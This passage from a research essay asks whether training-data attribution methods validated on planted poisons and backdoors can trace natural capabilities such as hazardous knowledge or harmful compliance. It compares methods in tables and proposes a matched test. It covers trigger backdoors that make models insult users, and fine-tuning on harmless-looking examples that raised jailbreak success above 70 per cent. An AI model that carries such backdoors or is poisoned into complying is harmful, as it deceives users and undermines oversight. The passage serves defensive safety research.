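Hazardous knowledge is much less concentrated than planted poisons. An experimenter typically plants tens or hundreds of examples, whereas the knowledge tested by WMDP probably comes from millions of documents. Some natural dispositions are closer to the planted case. In OLMo 2, deleting 3,000 of 378,341 preference pairs (0.8 per cent), chosen with LESS, halved the unwanted compliance. Reddy and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen by their gradients. Attacks on the model then succeeded over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

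Planted behaviour also stands out more than natural behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who argue that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, making the behaviour artificially easy to detect. Xiao and Aranguri argue that the loophole in OLMo 2 is a more realistic test because it came from ordinary training on varied data.

With a natural capability, it can even be hard to tell which answers to trace. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues got 36.3 per cent of the cloze questions right. If it knew about 15 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, guessing produced another 21 per cent. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. An investigator who used all the correct answers as queries would mostly be tracing guesses that no document had taught the model. By contrast, the models with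 the "TY" backdoor produced the insult for over 99 per cent of the triggered prompts.

This problem is smaller with better models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, which implies that it knew about four fifths of the answers it got right. Investigators could also keep only the questions that a model answers correctly in several wordings.

How much each difference matters depends on the method. RepT may have found the "TY" poisons by detecting the trigger. A question about virology contains no trigger, so RepT's success on the backdoor gives little reason to expect it to succeed on virology. A gradient method that finds a mislabelled response among thousands of ordinary ones is more likely to work on natural mislabelling, because the two tasks are nearly the same.

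### An apparent reversal in the ranking of methods

If planted tests ranked methods correctly, a developer could use them to choose a tool even without knowing how well it would do on natural text. For unsafe data, however, the ranking seems at first to reverse between planted and natural cases. Text-only classifiers usually beat attribution at finding DATE-LM's planted conversations, while attribution beat language model judges on OLMo 2 and in SafeTulu. The next table separates these results by how the researchers measured success.

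| Test | Cause | Measure | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATE-LM with look-alikes, Llama-3.1-8B | Planted | Area under the precision-recall curve | WildGuard, 0.82 against 0.37 for LESS |
| DATE-LM without look-alikes, 30 examples deleted | Planted | Worst-grade answers after retraining | LESS, ahead of WildGuard in nine of nine comparisons |
| OLMo 2, 3,000 pairs deleted | Natural | Harmful responses after retraining | Judge, 3.5% against 3.8% for LESS |
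| OLMo 2, 12,000 pairs deleted | Natural | Harmful responses after retraining | LESS, 3.1% against 3.9% for the judge |
| OLMo 2, 30,000 pairs deleted | Natural | Harmful responses after retraining | Activation difference, 2.9% against 3.6% for the judge |
| SafeTulu, 20 per cent of examples deleted | Natural | Attack success after retraining | Gradient filter, ahead of the judge on four of four models |

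Most of the reversal disappears when planted and natural cases are scored the same way. On the planted conversations of Jiao and colleagues, LESS beats WildGuard when the methods are scored by retraining instead of against the answer key, so the reversal can be explained without assuming that natural data favours attribution.

The content readers also differed. WildGuard was trained for the task, whereas the SafeTulu judge probably gave nearly all the examples the same score. Small changes in a judge's instructions can affect the order too. Xiao and Aranguri tried a second judge that also rated how well each response followed instructions. Deleting its top 3,000 examples cut harmful responses to 3.2 per cent, the lowest rate of any method for that number of deletions. With 30,000 deletions, the rate was 4.3 per cent, worse than with the original judge.

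The studies also used different attribution methods. On OLMo 2, neither LESS nor the activation method beat the judge at all three deletion sizes. Both natural studies included the researchers' own methods, which researchers usually have more opportunity to tune than rival methods. Xiao and Aranguri, for example, chose the layer for their activation method by testing which layers could best produce the unwanted behaviour. DATE-LM's toxicity test, by contrast, compared existing methods.

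### The danger of comparing three methods

DATE-LM also tests natural capabilities by using each method to choose fine-tuning data, so the methods' rankings on planted and natural tasks can be roughly compared within one benchmark. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the two planted tasks, without look-alikes, and for Llama 3 8B on the natural one. The last column averages the scores on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH.

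| Method | Unsafe conversations, AUPRC | Swapped entities, recall at 50 | Natural capabilities, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.625 | 62.1 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.491 | 61.2 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.567 | 0.626 | 60.6 |
| BM25 | not run | 0.313 | 60.7 |

The test with unsafe conversations ranks its three methods in the same order as the natural test. The swapped-entity test ranks Grad-Cos narrowly first, although it was the worst of the four methods at choosing data for natural capabilities. The rank correlation between the swapped-entity and natural results is −0.2. A researcher who had run only one of the planted tests could have reported perfect agreement with the natural test or no agreement, depending on which one they ran.

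Choosing data to add is also a different task from finding data to delete. Only representation similarity beat the random average of 61.8. We can't tell from this comparison which planted test better predicts success on hazardous knowledge, only that a match among three methods can easily mislead.

Nobody appears to have run the same attribution methods on matched planted and natural cases and used retraining to measure success on both. The nearest analogy is in database engineering. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, tested how well AI agents find the source of an error in a data pipeline, such as an outdated exchange rate that makes a revenue figure wrong. They injected faults into working pipelines and collected real faults for which they could run both the broken and the repaired version. The table gives the share of cases in which the agents correctly named the faulty object.

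| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| First | GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The three models ranked in the same order on injected and real faults in both comparisons, even though the injected and real faults in the first comparison had no types in common. The injected faults included duplicate keys and wrongly joined tables, while nearly all the real ones were queries that ran without an error but didn't do what the user intended.

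Three models are too few to show that the order carries over. They can be arranged in $3!=6$ ways, so a perfect match would arise by chance one time in six if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Two perfect matches would arise by chance one time in 36 if the comparisons were also independent. Kwok and colleagues make a similar point about their sample and do not claim that the order will generally hold.

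Stronger language models tend to do better at most tasks, so a stable ranking across tests is less surprising for them than it would be for attribution methods. No attribution method has shown a comparable general advantage, and in DATE-LM the methods' ranking changes even between planted tests.

### Agreement between methods

Another test of whether success carries over is whether methods that do equally well on planted examples also agree about ordinary data. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Loris Schoenegger and Benjamin Roth fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and compared how 12 methods ranked 1,000 random documents from each dataset. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, internal activations, outside text-embedding models or shared words. Four of the datasets were ordinary sets of instructions, maths,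 code and reading questions, and the fifth was DATE-LM's altered set for tracing facts.

They used two main measures of agreement between rankings. The first was the rank correlation over all 1,000 documents. The second was how well the difference between two documents' scores under one method predicts which of the two another method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Gradient methods and embedding models had a negligible rank correlation. For pairs of documents, only methods from the same family consistently predicted each other's choices more than 75 per cent of the time. Across families, only pairings of shared-word methods with embedding methods exceeded 65 per cent, and neither kind uses the studied model. These patterns varied little between models.

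Schoenegger and Roth didn't test which rankings were right, but the disagreement is still a problem for the argument from planted tests. Grad-Cos and representation similarity scored almost the same on DATE-LM's swapped entities. If two such methods rank ordinary documents in nearly unrelated orders, at least one of them is not ranking them correctly by influence, and a pass on planted examples would have been misleading for that method.

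That conclusion applies less strongly to the top of the ranking, which matters most to a developer. Most of 1,000 random documents have almost no bearing on a given query, so their order is largely noise. Two methods could order them differently and still find the same few important documents. A third measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, also showed agreement mainly between embedding models.

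Schoenegger and Roth also inspected 60 cases by hand, covering four of the methods, to see why two methods picked similar or different documents as the closest matches. BM25 often seemed to respond to repeated instructions and descriptions of imaginary users, which occur throughout these datasets. Its near-perfect recall on invented functions depended on names that occurred only in the right documents. In ordinary instruction data, the shared words may instead come from a template unrelated to what the model learned.

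### Whether accuracy carries over

Related results give little reason to expect that a method with 90 per cent recall on poisons would find a similar share of the text behind a natural capability, though nobody can measure that share directly. TRAK almost stopped working on T-REx when the pool grew from a few hundred sentences per query to 19.6 million. The facts and the answer key were the same, so a change in pool size alone can make an earlier score useless for predicting later performance.

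In *DataTrace*, the models ranked in the same order on injected and real faults, but their scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.69 on injected faults to 0.97 on real ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 0.41 to 0.05. A developer relying on DeepSeek's injected-fault score would have expected it to find about two fifths of the real faults, roughly eight times as many as it found.

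### Whether a method works at all

Success on planted examples doesn't guarantee that a method will meet even the minimum standard for natural cases, which is that deleting the top-ranked examples weakens the behaviour more than deleting random ones. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* comes closest to testing whether one predicts the other. Its methods had been checked on planted examples, but for most of the natural behaviours they did no better than random deletion. Attribution did clearly beat random deletion on OLMo 2 and in SafeTulu.

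A ranking of training examples can also be useful even when deleting the examples it selects doesn't have the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the 2.5 per cent of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5 per cent predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted each set or doubled its weight, and retrained with the rest of the training data in the same order.

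Neither change reliably moved abstention in the predicted direction or had more effect than the same change to random examples. Luo and colleagues then kept the selected instructions but replaced the responses with either statements that the question couldn't be answered or text that encouraged answering. This changed abstention far more than rewriting random examples did, and the effect lasted longer during training.

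EK-FAC had therefore found good instructions to use for teaching abstention, even though their original responses seemed to matter little. One asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, a question that a model should clearly learn to say it can't answer. Rewriting doesn't test where the original model learned to abstain, because it replaces the text whose influence is in question. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction. Success at rewriting therefore doesn't show that a developer could remove a capability by deleting the selected examples.

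The stricter standard is to beat a keyword search or topic filter. Yu and colleagues' repaired methods met it for T-REx facts after retraining, although the best of them had only matched BM25, a keyword search, at finding invented functions. No such comparison is available for hazardous knowledge, because Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC only with random deletion.

### Passing and failing a planted test

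Failing a planted test may be more informative than passing one, but this depends on planted causes being easier to find than natural ones. If they are, a method that misses planted causes should also miss natural ones, while a method that finds them may still fail on natural cases.

Suppose that 20 of 100 methods work on natural capabilities. If planted cases are strictly easier, all 20 pass the planted test. If 60 of the other 80 also pass, we can rule out any method that fails, but one that passes has only a 25 per cent chance of working on natural capabilities, barely higher than the 20 per cent chance it had before the test.

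Now suppose that planted cases are hard in some ways that natural ones aren't, so that 5 of the 20 good methods fail. Then 15 good methods and 60 bad ones pass, while 5 good ones and 20 bad ones fail. A method has a 20 per cent chance of working whether it passes or fails, so the developer learns nothing from the test.

There is some evidence for the easy version. Planted poisons are few and often oddly worded, their effects can be unmistakable, and experimenters usually hide them in pools far smaller than a pretraining corpus. But LESS is a clear counterexample. It did only slightly better than chance on the "TY" backdoor, yet it halved an unplanted behaviour in OLMo 2. A developer who had rejected LESS after the backdoor test would have thrown away a useful tool. (Xiao and Aranguri had adapted LESS to preference pairs, so the two versions weren't identical.)

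Li and colleagues say the backdoor failures occurred because the poisoned examples closely resemble the clean ones. In OLMo 2, a compliant response and a refusal differ from beginning to end. This gives gradient-based methods much more signal, so the natural cause was easier to find in this respect.

Gradient similarity also carries some signal about emergent misalignment, although Reddy and colleagues didn't check this by retraining. They also tested it on ordinary maths problems while choosing settings for their method. They used the similarity between each test problem's gradient and its nearest match in the training set to predict which problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.684, so there was some signal for a natural capability as well. They don't report how well shared wording would have predicted this.

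A failure on planted cases is more informative when its cause is known and is also present in natural data. TRAK's collapse in a pool of 19.6 million sentences is a serious warning, because pretraining corpora are at least that large. The dilution Yu and colleagues found is another, because natural documents also contain a few important sentences surrounded by other text. But part of the failure on their benchmark came from repeated training on the same documents, and a method that fails only for that reason might still work on a passage the model saw once.

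### A direct test

A better experiment would run the same methods on matched pairs of planted and natural targets. Researchers could start with the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which contain little knowledge of one subject. They could fine-tune one copy on real papers about part of that subject and another on papers about an invented organism. A harmless field such as medicine, which Rathi and Radford filtered out of their models, would work just as well. The two sets of papers should have the same number of documents, similar lengths and vocabulary, and the same number of training passes. After training, the two copies should be equally good at answering questions about the material they were trained on.

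The queries should be the model's own answers, since using held-out examples from the training source as queries made DATE-LM's poisons look much easier to trace. For each target, every method should select the same number of tokens to delete, so that no method gains an advantage by selecting longer documents. The comparison should include BM25, an embedding model, a topic filter and a language model judge, as well as gradient and activation methods.

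Retraining gives both halves of a pair a common measure. Let $B_m$ be the strength of the behaviour after deleting what method $m$ chose, $B_r$ its strength after deleting the same amount at random, and $B_0$ its strength in a model that never saw any of the relevant text. The method's effect is then

$$E_m=\frac{B_r-B_m}{B_r-B_0}.$$

A value of 0 means the method did no better than random deletion, and a value of 1 means its deletions removed the whole behaviour. On OLMo 2 with 30,000 deletions, 6.7 per cent of responses were harmful after random deletion and 2.9 per cent after deletion by the activation method. The model almost never complied before preference training, so $B_0$ is close to zero and the effect is about 0.57 for the activation method, 0.46 for the judge and 0.13 for LESS.

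If researchers had $E_m$ for every method and target, they could compare how the methods rank on planted and natural text, see how much the effects shrink on natural text, and check which methods still beat BM25. Eight methods would be enough for a meaningful ranking, since unrelated rankings would have a rank correlation of 0.64 or more only about one time in twenty. The methods should come from several families, because eight variants of gradient similarity would tend to succeed or fail together.

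Testing eight methods on four matched pairs (eight cases) with three random seeds would take $8\times8\times3=192$ retraining runs, plus controls. That is feasible for fine-tuning, since Quirke and colleagues retrained 400 copies of GPT-2 for a single evaluation. For pretraining, it would be practical only with small models, so the result would have to be extrapolated to the systems developers worry about most.

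To tell redundancy from a wrong ranking, the researchers should also train models only on the examples each method ranked highest, and try deleting different numbers of examples. They could then make the planted text more natural one step at a time, for example by spreading a procedure over several documents or hiding it in articles about something else. If the methods performed in the same order at every step, the researchers would have more reason to trust that order on natural text.

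### What an auditor could claim from planted poisons

An auditor who has tested a method only on planted poisons can report how many it found, the type of poison, the size of the pool and the model used. Those results would justify using the method to screen a similar fine-tuning set for similar poisons. If the method also beat BM25, a keyword search, and deleting the examples it chose weakened the behaviour more than deleting BM25's, the auditor could add that the method found influential examples that keyword search missed.

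The auditor could not use the same result to tell a developer that a model learned its virology from the highest-ranked virology papers. If the method found nothing suspicious in a pretraining corpus, the auditor still could not certify that the corpus is free of text that teaches hazardous skills. Either assurance would require a removal-and-retrain test on the natural capability itself, or at least on a close and harmless substitute.
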